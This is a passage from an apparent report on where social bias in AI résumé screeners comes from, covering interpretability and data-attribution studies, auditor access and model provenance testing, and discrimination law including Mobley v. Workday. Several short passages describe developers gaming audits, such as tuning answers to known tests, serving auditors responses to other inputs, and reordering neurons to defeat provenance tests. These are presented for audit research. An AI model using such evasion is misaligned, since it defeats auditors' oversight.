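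The researchers explain that tracing shows which states carry a piece of information, while editing tests where a change will alter the output. A model builds up information over many layers, so an edit at one layer may override what others contribute. Tracing can therefore be right about where the information is and still be a poor guide to where to edit. The experiments covered only simple facts in two models of up to six billion weights, and stereotypes may behave differently.

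The mortgage experiments suggest that the objection applies to race too. Tripathy and Buckmann found that Gemma-3 approved 27.3% of applications with White names and 27.1% of those with Black names. The average difference between the model's internal states for the two versions of an application grew until the second-last layer. The researchers then added multiples of this difference to the states of 32 approved applicants with White names. In layers 18 to 24, adding 40 times the difference turned nearly all the approvals into rejections. The same intervention had little effect in the later layers, where the difference was largest.

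A change forty times the effect of a name is far larger than any real application would produce, so the result shows that the information can affect a decision, but not that it normally does. The reverse change, from Black towards White, had much less effect. In Qwen2.5 14B, the sensitive layers came later and applicants with Black names were affected most, so even a successful edit might not carry over to another model.

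Karvonen and Marks edited every layer, so they did not have to choose a site. An employer that wants a smaller change could try the edit at several layers and compare the screener's impact ratio and accuracy on applications it did not use to choose the layer. The objection matters less to someone who only wants to know whether a bias is inherited. If a state from the pretrained model still produces the bias in the finished screener, that is evidence of inheritance, even if the best place to repair the bias is elsewhere.

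## Which pretraining data produced the bias?

A social bias in a language model usually comes from patterns spread across very many ordinary documents, so researchers can rarely trace it to a few of them. To show that a pattern contributes to the bias, they can edit the training text and repeat part of the training. In two studies that did this, changing the pronouns in the text reduced gender bias about occupations. Counting words or estimating each document's influence takes less computation and mainly helps researchers decide what to test.

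### Counting words that appear together

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two words appear near each other with how common each word is:

PMI(u, v) = log₂[P(u, v) ÷ (P(u) × P(v))]

P(u) and P(v) are the fractions of words in the corpus (the training text) that are u and v. P(u, v) is the number of times u and v appear together, divided by the total number of words in the corpus.

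Suppose a corpus of 100 million words contains "Italy" 10,000 times, "lazy" 5,000 times and "diligent" 2,500 times. "Lazy" is within 40 words of 64 of the mentions of "Italy", and "diligent" is within 40 words of 16. The PMI is 7 for "lazy" and 6 for "diligent". The difference of 1 means that "lazy" appears near "Italy" twice as often as "diligent" does, after allowing for how common each word is. The raw counts differ by a factor of four, but "lazy" is twice as common in the corpus as a whole. Even unrelated words would have a PMI of about 6.3 here, because such a wide window includes many pairs by chance, but subtracting one PMI from the other removes this effect.

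Yahia and colleagues calculated this difference for the sentence pairs in their two main benchmarks, using samples of the pretraining text of Olmo 2 1B and Pythia 1B. They checked whether each model preferred the stereotype more strongly in pairs where the difference favoured it more, controlling for word frequency and sentence length. There was no correlation before training. From step 2,000 onwards, the correlation was positive and statistically significant in both models, and in Olmo 2 it largely persisted after post-training. But with roughly 2,000 pairs, a correlation of only 0.05 would be significant, so this result does not show that co-occurrence is a major cause of the bias.

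In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) compared a corpus with a model's output. They took up to 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations from Dolma, Olmo 7B's pretraining corpus, and counted gendered words in the sentences that mentioned the occupation. Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 85%.

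They then had three versions of the model write more than three million texts about people in these jobs. This table shows women's share of the texts minus their share in the corpus, in percentage points:

| Occupations | Base model | After training on example answers | After preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation and repair | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |
| Construction and extraction | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
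| Cleaning | +2.7 | +11.2 | +29.3 |
| Management | −5.8 | +17.8 | +44.0 |
| Life and social science | −5.4 | +31.6 | +51.8 |
| Average | −8.5 | +10.5 | +27.1 |

The gender shares in the base model's texts correlated strongly with those in the corpus, but women appeared even less often in the model's texts. Thaler and colleagues call this amplification. Some of it may come from their counting method. They discarded any text that contained both male and female words, which lowers the minority's share. If 30% of gendered words were female and each text contained two, chosen independently, only 16% of the remaining texts would be counted as female. In practice, the words in a text often refer to the same person, so the distortion is probably smaller.

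Instruction training reversed the shortage of women, though manual jobs still gained the fewest women. The proportions in the later training data don't explain the reversal, because 61% of the gendered associations in the example answers were male. The preference data also leaned male, but less so in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones. Preference tuning rewards that difference, so it could still have pushed the model towards women. The prompts may also account for part of the change, because the base model completed sentences while the other two models answered questions.

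### Editing the data and retraining

Text that pairs "surgeon" with "he" differs from other text in many ways. For example, it probably contains more men's names. A correlation therefore can't show whether the pronouns themselves matter. Researchers can test this by changing the pronouns and repeating part of the training.

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) repeated the last 7% of pretraining for four models of 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, replacing masculine pronouns in the text with feminine ones. The text and its order were otherwise the same. Bias fell in all four models on WinoBias, which tests whether a model links pronouns to stereotypical occupations. The largest model went from favouring the stereotypes to favouring their opposites. Gender bias on CrowS-Pairs also fell, and scores on a test of general language ability changed little.

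Because Biderman and colleagues only changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones, their models may partly have learned to predict "she" everywhere. That would weaken the stereotype that surgeons are men but strengthen the stereotype that nurses are women.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, ran a more targeted test, among the most direct recent evidence on where a social bias comes from. They worked with early checkpoints of Olmo 2 1B and 7B and followed these steps:

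1. They found WinoBias sentences that a model understood correctly when the pronoun fitted the stereotype but misunderstood when it did not.
2. They searched the batch of training text that the model had read just before this test for documents that mentioned the occupations in those sentences.
3. They changed the stereotypical pronouns in those documents to the opposite gender, in separate experiments for male and female stereotypes.
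4. They went back to the checkpoint saved before that batch, trained it on the edited version and compared the result with a model trained on the original.

The edits reduced the bias in both models and for both kinds of stereotype. Even identical runs gave slightly different results, which the researchers attribute to the way training is divided among many processors. But they ran each condition three times, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the reduction.

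Nadkarni and colleagues measured the effect immediately after training on the edited text. They didn't test whether it would last through the rest of pretraining, when the model would see far more unedited text. The Pythia experiment is more informative on this point because its edits continued to the end of pretraining.

A separate experiment on facts suggests that co-occurrence counts miss some of the relevant documents. Just before the model would have learned a fact, the researchers replaced every document in the batch that mentioned both halves of it, such as "Paris" and "France". Accuracy fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline of always guessing the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either half stopped the learning completely, but required replacing 17% to 44% of the batch. If models learn stereotypes in a similar way, deleting every sentence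 that contains both "nurse" and "she" would leave part of the association in place.

### Removing whole sources

A developer would find it easier to drop a source, such as Reddit, than to edit millions of documents. Yahia and colleagues tested this with 25 models from a collection called DataDecide. Each had about one billion weights and learned from 100 billion tokens, and only the mixture of text differed. These are some of the results, as the percentage of pairs in which the model preferred the stereotype:

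| Pretraining data | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma 1.7, complete | 56.2 | 61.0 |
| Dolma 1.7 without Reddit | 56.3 | 60.4 |
| Dolma 1.7 without Flan (instructions) | 55.3 | 61.4 |
| Dolma 1.7 without code | 57.1 | 61.6 |
| DCLM-Baseline, a web corpus | 59.2 | 61.9 |
| DCLM-Baseline, strictest educational filter | 52.0 | 60.0 |

Removing one source from Dolma changed the overall scores by less than a point, within the margin of error of about two points. Scores for particular groups moved in different directions. Without Reddit, gender bias fell on both benchmarks, but race bias rose on one and fell on the other. Removing Flan lowered the overall CrowS-Pairs score but raised its physical appearance score.

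Some of these shifts could be due to chance, because the study includes only one training run for each recipe. The score for physical appearance is especially unreliable, as the repeated Pythia runs showed. The total amount of text stayed the same when a source was removed, so the model without Reddit was also trained on more text from every other source, and its score reflects both changes.

Filtering sometimes had a larger effect. The strictest educational filter kept only a small part of DCLM-Baseline and lowered its CrowS-Pairs score by seven points, but its StereoSet score by only two. But a filter that works on one corpus may fail on another. Keeping the top 10% of documents ranked by a different quality classifier lowered the CrowS-Pairs score by 1.9 points for DCLM-Baseline and raised it by 3.7 for Falcon+CC. A developer would therefore need to test a filter on its own data, using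 more than one measure of bias.

### Estimating the influence of each document

Retraining a model once for every document would be the most direct way to find the documents responsible, but no one could afford it. Training-data attribution covers methods that estimate how much particular training examples contributed to a model's behaviour. One of the main methods, the influence function, estimates what would happen if a document z were missing:

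change in bias ≈ (1/n) × ∇B · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Reading from the right:

- ∇L(z) is the slope of the model's error on document z, for each weight. It shows which way the document was pulling the weights.
- H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the total error rises when the weights move. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, gives large movements in directions that the other documents hardly constrain and small ones elsewhere.
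- ∇B is the slope of the bias score, which converts the movement of the weights into a change in bias.
- n is the number of training documents. Each document's influence shrinks as n grows.

Suppose a model with a single weight is trained on 1,000 documents. The slope of the error on one document is −8, so that document pulled the weight upwards. If H is 4, removing the document changes the weight by about −8 ÷ 4 ÷ 1,000 = −0.002. If the bias score rises by 0.5 for each unit of weight, the bias score falls by about 0.001.

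For a model with a billion weights, H would have a billion rows and columns, or 10¹⁸ entries. That is too many to calculate and invert, so researchers use simplified versions of H. The formula also assumes that training reached the lowest possible error, that the error has a simple bowl shape, and that only a small part of the data is removed. Large language models don't meet the first two assumptions.

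The method worked very well on word vectors, an older and simpler technology. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) traced the tendency of these vectors to place male words near science and female words near the arts. They trained GloVe, which builds vectors from counts of words that appear together, on Simple English Wikipedia and on 20 years of New York Times articles. By treating some of GloVe's parameters as fixed, they could calculate the effect on each word separately. For the newspaper, this replaced one enormous Hessian with a 200-by-200 matrix for each word.

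They checked the estimates by removing sets of documents and retraining. The predicted changes in bias correlated closely with the actual changes, with an r² of at least 0.985. On Wikipedia, removing the ten documents the method ranked highest cut the bias by 40%, while removing ten chosen by a simpler co-occurrence measure cut it by 4%. Removing 10,000 newspaper articles, less than 1% of the total, also reduced the bias in word2vec, a different kind of word vector, from 1.35 to 0.11.

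Many of the articles that increased the bias were unobjectionable, such as obituaries of male scientists. Another article listed 60 new members of an academy of sciences, nearly all of them men. Articles that reduced the bias included interviews with female scientists and a report on the barriers facing women in astronomy. Some of the most influential articles contained none of the science or arts words used in the test, so a search for those words would have missed them.

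Removing 0.07% of the newspaper's articles reversed the measured bias partly because the test was sensitive to rare words. Most articles had almost no effect, and Brunet and colleagues found that many of the influential ones concerned astronomy or contained "hers". "Astronomy" and "hers" were among the rarest words in the test, and a handful of articles can move a rare word's vector a long way. The method may therefore find the documents that most affect a particular score, even when the wider association comes from many others.

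Checking influence estimates for a language model takes a lot of computing time. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours for the retraining alone. Different methods can also identify different data as important. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type of method may give an incomplete view, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supported their claim. In a dispute over a hiring tool, it would make sense for both sides to agree on the method before anyone sees the results. An edit-and-retrain experiment is still better evidence, because it measures the change in bias that an influence function only estimates.

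### Matching outputs to training text

Another approach searches the training data for phrases that the model has written. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for Olmo models across 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. It takes about 4.5 seconds per answer because an alphabetical index covers every position in the text, so the system can look up a phrase the way a person looks up a word in a dictionary.

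The system finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the data and keeps those made of the least common words. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by how well they match the whole conversation. A user can see, for example, that a sentence about the Space Needle also appears on a particular web page.

Liu and colleagues warn that users should not treat the matching documents as causes of the output. A model that writes "nurses are caring" might have written the same words without the matching document, because thousands of other documents express the same idea in different words. A different document could also have had a large effect on the model without sharing any long phrase with its answer. To show that a matching document was a cause, a researcher would have to remove or change it and retrain the model.

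Exact matching can also miss the source of a text that has been slightly changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with the variables renamed. In longer passages, the renaming broke the matches into short fragments that many documents shared, and the true source no longer ranked first. Paraphrased stereotypes would probably cause the same problem.

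A model's decisions contain even less text to match. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to moral judgements by Olmo 2 32B. About 86% of the matching text was in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1% was in the decision, though decisions are probably much shorter than the reasoning. The hypothetical résumé screener produces only a number from 0 to 100, so OLMoTrace would have no words to look up. The tool could still help researchers explore how a corpus describes a group before they design an experiment.

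### Why the source often remains unknown

Even someone with complete access to the data might not be able to list documents to delete. Most occupations in Dolma lean male, and the text responsible includes news reports, biographies and fiction that are individually harmless. Deleting all of it would remove much of what the model needs to learn about those occupations. Changing the balance by editing pronouns or adding other text is more realistic, but only the model's developer can do that before pretraining.

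Most developers of commercial models do not release their training data. The experiments therefore rely on open models such as Olmo and Pythia, and the models that researchers retrained had at most seven billion weights. The results make it plausible that word patterns also contribute to gender bias in closed models, but they can't show which text is responsible in those models.

An employer does have its own fine-tuning data, which is small enough to test directly. It could retrain the screener without one manager's past decisions, using several random seeds, and check whether the gap between men and women shrinks. If removing or correcting any part of this data makes little difference, the pretrained model becomes a more likely source of the bias, although the employer still wouldn't know which pretraining documents were responsible.

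## What can an auditor establish with limited access?

An auditor who can only send applications to a screener can show that it treats groups unequally, but not where the inequality came from. If the auditor also knows which pretrained model the screener started from, testing both gives weak evidence of inheritance. Stronger evidence requires the weights of both models, and finding the text that caused the bias requires the training data.

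### Four levels of access

| What the auditor has | What the auditor can do | What this can show about origin |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the finished system | Run matched-application tests | Nothing, only that the system responds to a name, dialect or other signal |
| Queries, plus the identity of the pretrained model | Run the same matched test on both models | Whether the pretrained model has a similar bias, which makes inheritance plausible |
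| Weights of both models | Compare and exchange internal states | Whether the pretrained association still affects the finished system |
| Weights and training data | Swap models, correct records, or edit text and retrain | Whether a particular model or body of data contributes to the disparity |

The employer with the hypothetical résumé screener is between the last two levels. It has its own hiring records and the weights of both the screener and the open-weight model it downloaded, but not the pretraining text. Outsiders usually have much less. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that external researchers often rely on queries alone. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* reported that evaluators of the leading developers' models rarely, if ever, received training data or model internals. A court can order a company to disclose more, and EU law requires some documentation.

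Even the second level depends on knowing which pretrained model the vendor used. The vendor may refuse to say, and documentation can be wrong. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found strong evidence that one version of Pythia was trained on a different version of its dataset than the one documented.

### Testing whether one model derives from another

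Model provenance testing is a way to check a model's origin from its outputs or weights. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a test that needs only queries:

1. Send the same random prompts to the suspect model, the possible parent and several control models that are not its ancestors.
2. Count how often the suspect gives the same next token as each of the others.
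3. Check whether it matches the possible parent significantly more often than it matches every control.

Suppose the suspect matches the possible parent on 420 of 1,000 prompts and the closest control on 350. A two-proportion test gives a z of about 3.2, and chance would produce a lead that large less than once in a thousand tries. Each extra control adds another opportunity for a false result, so the threshold gets stricter as controls are added. With ten controls, the smallest p-value must be below 0.005, and the limit rises in steps to 0.05 for the largest.

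Across more than 600 public models with up to four billion weights, the test found 80% to 90% of the true relationships, and 90% to 95% of the parents it identified were correct. With more prompts, it found more true relationships but also produced more false ones, because it began to detect weak similarities between unrelated models. The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10% of the parents it identified in the more varied of two collections were correct.

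Prompt formatting can also make this test fail. Chat models usually receive prompts wrapped in extra formatting, which can change the next word they produce. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) tried the test on 770 pairs of public models. Its AUC, the probability that a related pair scores higher than an unrelated one, was 0.556, little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. When every model received plain prompts, the AUC was 0.988.

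Zhang and colleagues avoid much of this problem by comparing answers to 40 multiple-choice questions. They choose questions that the possible parent consistently gets wrong, with answers that an unrelated model seldom gives. Shared mistakes are better evidence of a relationship than shared correct answers. In one example, the instruction-trained version of Qwen 2.5 7B gave its parent's answer to 39 of the 40 questions, while a separately trained Qwen 3 model gave it to ten.

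Across the 770 pairs, this method had an AUC of 0.967 and detected 87.8% of related pairs at a false positive rate of 1%. That false positive rate is still a problem for an auditor who doesn't already suspect a particular pretrained model, since comparing one screener with 200 unrelated models would produce about two false matches. Zhang and colleagues say that nobody should attribute a model based on their test alone.

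The test by Kuditipudi and colleagues controls false positives more firmly. Language models remember text from late in training slightly better than text from early on, so the researchers check whether the suspect model gives higher probabilities to passages that the possible parent was trained on later. Developers normally shuffle their data, so a model with no connection to that training run should not show this pattern, even if it learned from the same text. The p-value was about one in 100 million or lower for all but six of the more than 40 models tested that were fine-tuned from Pythia and Olmo. However, the test requires the order of the training data, which only the developer has unless the model is fully open.

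The weights give the clearest evidence of whether two models share a starting point. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that pairs each neuron in one model with a similar neuron in the other. If the neurons pair up in order (1 with 1, 2 with 2 and so on), the models almost certainly share a starting point, because models trained from separate random weights pair up in a jumbled order. Among 21 models with the same design as Llama 7B, the test found all 69 related pairs, even though one model had trained on a further 750 billion tokens after starting from its parent's weights.

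Only a test of the weights would work on the hypothetical résumé screener. The screener returns a score from 0 to 100, so an auditor can't read its next word or ask it a multiple-choice question.

### What provenance tests miss

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on text that a "teacher" model generated. The student could learn the teacher's biases without receiving any of its weights. Zhu and colleagues define a student with its own random starting weights as independent of its teacher, so their test would not link the two.

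Detecting distillation often depends on a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the teacher's text, as *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) explains. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on text from two watermarked teachers. Its test detected about 80% of the students' texts and falsely flagged about 1% of texts from students of unwatermarked teachers. But the test works only if the teacher's developer added the watermark in advance. A test of the students' weights would find only Llama, where the weights came from, and not the model that produced their new training text.

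Heavy retraining can also hide the relationship between two models. Nikolić and colleagues warn that their test becomes less sensitive when later training greatly changes a model's outputs. In Kuditipudi and colleagues' tests, the three fine-tuned Pythia models with the weakest evidence of a link had also become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so retraining enough to hide the link seems to damage the model.

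Someone trying to avoid detection can also reorder a network's neurons, which leaves its outputs unchanged but defeats the simplest test by Zhu and colleagues. They developed another test that works after reordering, and even after someone retrains individual layers, but it doesn't give exact p-values. The tests by Nikolić and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues rely on the assumption that nobody is trying to evade them.

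A positive provenance test shows only that the screener came from a particular pretrained model. The bias could still have come from the employer's records.

### Are queries enough for a rigorous audit?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that a rigorous audit needs more than black-box access, which only lets auditors send inputs and see outputs. White-box access adds the weights and internal states, and outside-the-box access adds information such as training data and documentation.

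They argue that a system has far too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. A system that passes simple tests for discrimination may still be biased in ways those tests don't trigger. A developer who knows the tests can also change the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. Nor can auditors tell from queries alone which part of a system caused a result. If a vendor puts a keyword filter in front of a language model, for example, an auditor who sees only the final decisions might blame the model for the filter's rejections. Access to data, by contrast, helps auditors trace a problem to its source.

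How much limited access matters depends on the purpose of the audit. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained neural networks to audit 1,650 small classifiers. One task was to estimate the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. More queries typically reduced the error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while access to the classifiers' internals reduced it by only 1 to 3. This makes sense because the difference can be estimated from outputs alone.

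In another task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the classifier's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only the final yes-or-no answers did no better than chance (an AUC of 0.50), however many queries they made. Also giving them the raw scores and all the internal layers raised the average AUC to roughly 0.7. The classifiers had only five inputs, so these figures won't apply to a language model, but they suggest that an employer's honesty matters greatly in a query-based audit.

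Neither task involved tracing a bias to its origin. Queries alone can't do that, because biases from different sources can produce the same decisions.

Developers object to deeper access on grounds of secrecy, security and the resources it requires. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practices at the group's member companies, recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and model weights. It also says that repeating a developer's tests takes substantial time and computing power. The report covers severe risks such as weapons development rather than discrimination, but the same concerns would apply to a bias audit. Kuditipudi and colleagues note that developers may also withhold training data because they fear copyright claims or want to keep an advantage over competitors.

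*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a more moderate case for queries. It treats them as the minimum for an informative audit and notes that they show the system's actual behavior with fewer risks than deeper access.

Casper and colleagues accept that leaks are a serious concern but think companies can manage them. An auditor could run analyses through an interface that never releases the weights, or work in a secure room at the company under a confidentiality agreement. Financial auditors already work under strict rules on confidentiality and conflicts of interest. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes specialised hardware that would reveal selected internal signals without exposing the weights.

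The secrecy argument is weak for the weights of an open model, which anyone can download. It is stronger for pretraining data. The employer has a separate reason to protect its hiring records, which contain applicants' personal information. Querying the system should be enough to establish a disparity if the auditor can trust the answers. If the origin of the disparity is disputed, the auditor has a good reason to ask for more access.

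### When applicants' race or disability is unknown

An outcome audit also requires data on which group each applicant belongs to, which the model's developer doesn't have. Many applicants don't state their race, and they may be even less willing to disclose a disability. Auditors sometimes infer race from names and addresses, although New York City forbids this in its required audits. Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues (2024), in *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved*, warn that such methods often give biased estimates, especially for minority groups. Adding contextual information improved the estimates in their tests on home-loan and voter data.

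Even random errors can hide a disparity. Take the earlier example of a screener that advances 300 of 1,000 white applicants and 84 of 400 Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.70. An auditor's method correctly identifies 90% of the white applicants and 70% of the Black applicants, and its mistakes are unrelated to the screener's decisions:

| Inferred group | White applicants in it | Black applicants in it | Share advanced |
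|---|---|---|---|
| White | 900 | 120 | 28.9% |
| Black | 100 | 280 | 23.4% |

The measured ratio is 0.234 ÷ 0.289, or about 0.81, so a screener that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass it. This happens because each inferred group is a mixture of the real groups, which makes the measured rates closer together than the real groups' rates.

*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) warns that using inferred race can make a fair system look unfair, as well as hide a real disparity. The first problem can arise when errors in inferred race are related to the system's decisions. For example, if the method labels people in poor neighbourhoods as Black, and the screener rejects people from those neighbourhoods regardless of race, the auditor will overestimate the racial gap. The paper suggests alternatives to inferring race, such as having a trusted third party do the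 audit.

Matched-application tests avoid the problem because the tester decides what each application signals. The tester can also cover disability, for example by adding membership of a deaf students' society to one version of a résumé. But these tests can't replace an outcome audit.

### An ordered procedure for the résumé screener

It makes sense to start with the tests that need the fewest resources and continue only while the answer would change what someone does. An outside auditor who can only query the system can do half of step 2, and can also do step 1 if the employer shares its decisions, while the employer can do nearly everything.

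1. Audit the outcomes. Calculate impact ratios at the cut-off recruiters actually use, including for combined groups. The auditor can stop if selection rates are close and the sample is large enough to rule out a serious gap. If about 30% of 1,000 men and 30% of 1,000 women pass, the margin of error is about four percentage points, which makes a true ratio below about 0.87 unlikely. This conclusion holds only for applicants like those in the data. A claimant who only needs to prove a disparity can stop at a clearly low ratio.

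2. Run the same matched test on the screener and its pretrained model. If a large test shows almost no gap in the screener, the auditor can stop investigating the signals it covered. The disparity may come from real differences in experience or from a signal the test left out. If only the screener has a gap, the employer's records are the more likely source, and the auditor can go straight to them in step 5. If both models have a similar gap, the next step is to change the pretrained model.

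3. Swap the pretrained model. The employer fine-tunes a different one on the same records, using several random seeds for each model. It can stop if the disparity shrinks by more than the seeds vary and the new screener performs as well. That gives the employer a repair, as well as good evidence that the original model contributed. If the disparity remains, the two pretrained models may share the bias, or the records may be enough to produce it.

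4. Test the internal states. This is worth the effort if the employer can't switch models, or if the parties disagree about the source. The auditor can stop if states from the pretrained model still produce the bias in the screener, or if removing a race direction found in the pretrained model closes the screener's gap. Either result is evidence that the association survived fine-tuning. A negative result settles little, because fine-tuning may have changed how the network represents the association without removing it.

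5. Test the data. The employer should begin with its own records, retraining the screener with corrected decisions or without those of one manager. It can stop if this closes the gap by more than the seeds vary. Outsiders can edit the pretraining text and retrain only if the model is fully open, like Olmo. For a screener built on Qwen 3 or Gemma 3, they have to stop without knowing which text was responsible.

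## Who is legally responsible for an inherited bias, and does its origin matter?

In the United States and the European Union, an employer that uses a biased screening tool is usually liable for the result, wherever the bias came from. The bias's origin matters more in deciding whether a software vendor shares the liability. It would also matter more to employers if courts adopted the narrow reading of disparate-impact law that the US Justice Department published in June 2026.

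### Developer, vendor and employer

Up to three companies may have contributed to an applicant's rejection. A developer trains the general model, a vendor turns it into a screening product, and an employer uses that product. In the hypothetical résumé screener example, the employer also does the vendor's work.

Under Title VII, the practice at issue is using the model to screen applicants, so proving that the bias came from pretraining is no defence. Blaming segregated schools likewise did not help Duke Power in *Griggs*.

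Blaming the pretrained model could even weaken the employer's position, because a preference learned from web text is hard to present as a job requirement.

The employer might try to recover its losses from a supplier, but whether it can depends mostly on their contract. It has little chance of recovering them from the developer of a downloaded open model. Qwen 3, for example, is released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which provides the model "as is" and disclaims most liability.

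Applicants would also struggle to sue the developer. Title VII covers employers and their agents, employment agencies, unions and training programmes. A developer that publishes a model's weights doesn't choose applicants for anyone, and may never learn that an employer has used them. A vendor is more closely involved in the hiring decision, and a court in California is considering whether Title VII covers one.

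### *Mobley v. Workday*

Workday sells human-resources software, including tools that compare applicants with job postings. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's AI tools and was rejected every time (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). His résumé lists Morehouse, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs say could signal his race.

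The plaintiffs also cite testimony that Workday's system handled more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024, or about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If every application had that chance of an offer, 100 rejections in a row would happen about four times in 10,000. But applicants' chances differ greatly, so a long run of rejections isn't enough to identify the cause.

The case against Workday began with claims of race, age and disability discrimination. Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* lists claims under several federal laws and a claim under California law that Workday aided and abetted discrimination. The plaintiffs later added a claim of discrimination against women. Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the disparate-impact claims proceed.

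Workday mainly argues that its customers make the decisions. But federal discrimination laws also cover an employer's agents, and in 2024 Judge Lin accepted that Workday could plausibly be an agent. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) repeats her reasoning, which was that Mobley had alleged that employers delegate a traditional hiring function, rejecting applicants, to software that was "participating in the decision-making process". The EEOC had backed Mobley, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes.

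Lin contrasted this with an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age. The spreadsheet's maker would not be liable as an agent, because the employer alone chose the criterion. Origin can therefore matter to a vendor even when it doesn't matter to an employer. The vendor has a defence if the employer's own criteria produce the disparity, but if the vendor's model produces it, the vendor has contributed to the decision. A bias inherited from someone else's pretrained model would probably count against the vendor too, since the employer did not choose it, but Lin has not had to decide that.

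In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action, which people join by opting in. It covers people aged 40 and over who have applied for jobs since September 2020 and whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. Mobley needed only plausible allegations at this stage, and the ruling's immediate effect was to let him notify other applicants. Workday objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people, because employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software. Lin replied that allegedly widespread discrimination is no reason to withhold notice.

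The complaint does allege a source for the bias. It claims that one tool, Workday Assessment Connector, learns only from a company's current employees and recommends fewer candidates from a protected group after detecting that the employer disfavours them. Workday said the tool only connects employers to other companies' AI features, and argued that any effect would vary with each employer's workforce. Lin left open how much of a disparity might come from employers' preferences and how much from Workday's algorithms, but held that the same evidence could answer that question for the whole group.

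Two rulings in 2026 then settled most of what the lawsuit could cover. On March 6, Lin held that applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. HR Dive (2026) notes that two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held the opposite, so this holding may be overturned on appeal. Lin dismissed some California claims and one plaintiff's disability claim, but let the plaintiffs amend them.

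The plaintiffs amended their claims, and on June 22 the judge allowed most of them to proceed. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), she held that California law can protect applicants in other states because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also allowed the claim that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs such as gaps in employment.

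On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse to certify wider classes alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which cites both court filings, reports Workday's argument that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the discovery data did not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

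If Workday describes the expert's work accurately, the plaintiffs still lack important evidence, because they must eventually show that the software caused a disparity. Workday also argues that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weaker, because most applications fail even without a biased tool. If such a tool halved older applicants' chance of an offer from 8% to 4%, their failure rate would rise from 92% to 96%, and few individuals would notice the difference.

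Neither side appears to have blamed a general-purpose pretrained model. The plaintiffs attribute the bias to employers' existing workforces, which Workday disputes. Workday says that two companies built the three features now at issue and trained them on different data, but it uses this to argue against treating the applicants as one group.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. In February 2026, EEOC Chair Andrea Lucas asked the Justice Department whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as her agency had been applying them.

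The department answered on June 9. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concludes that they were not. Its central argument is that employers will make decisions based on race to avoid lawsuits over statistics, and that the government is therefore indirectly causing discrimination that the Constitution forbids. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters did better than others. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that the city had discriminated by doing so.

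The opinion would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination, with three limits:

1. An employer has to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Selection procedures such as aptitude tests count as job-related unless the claimant shows otherwise.
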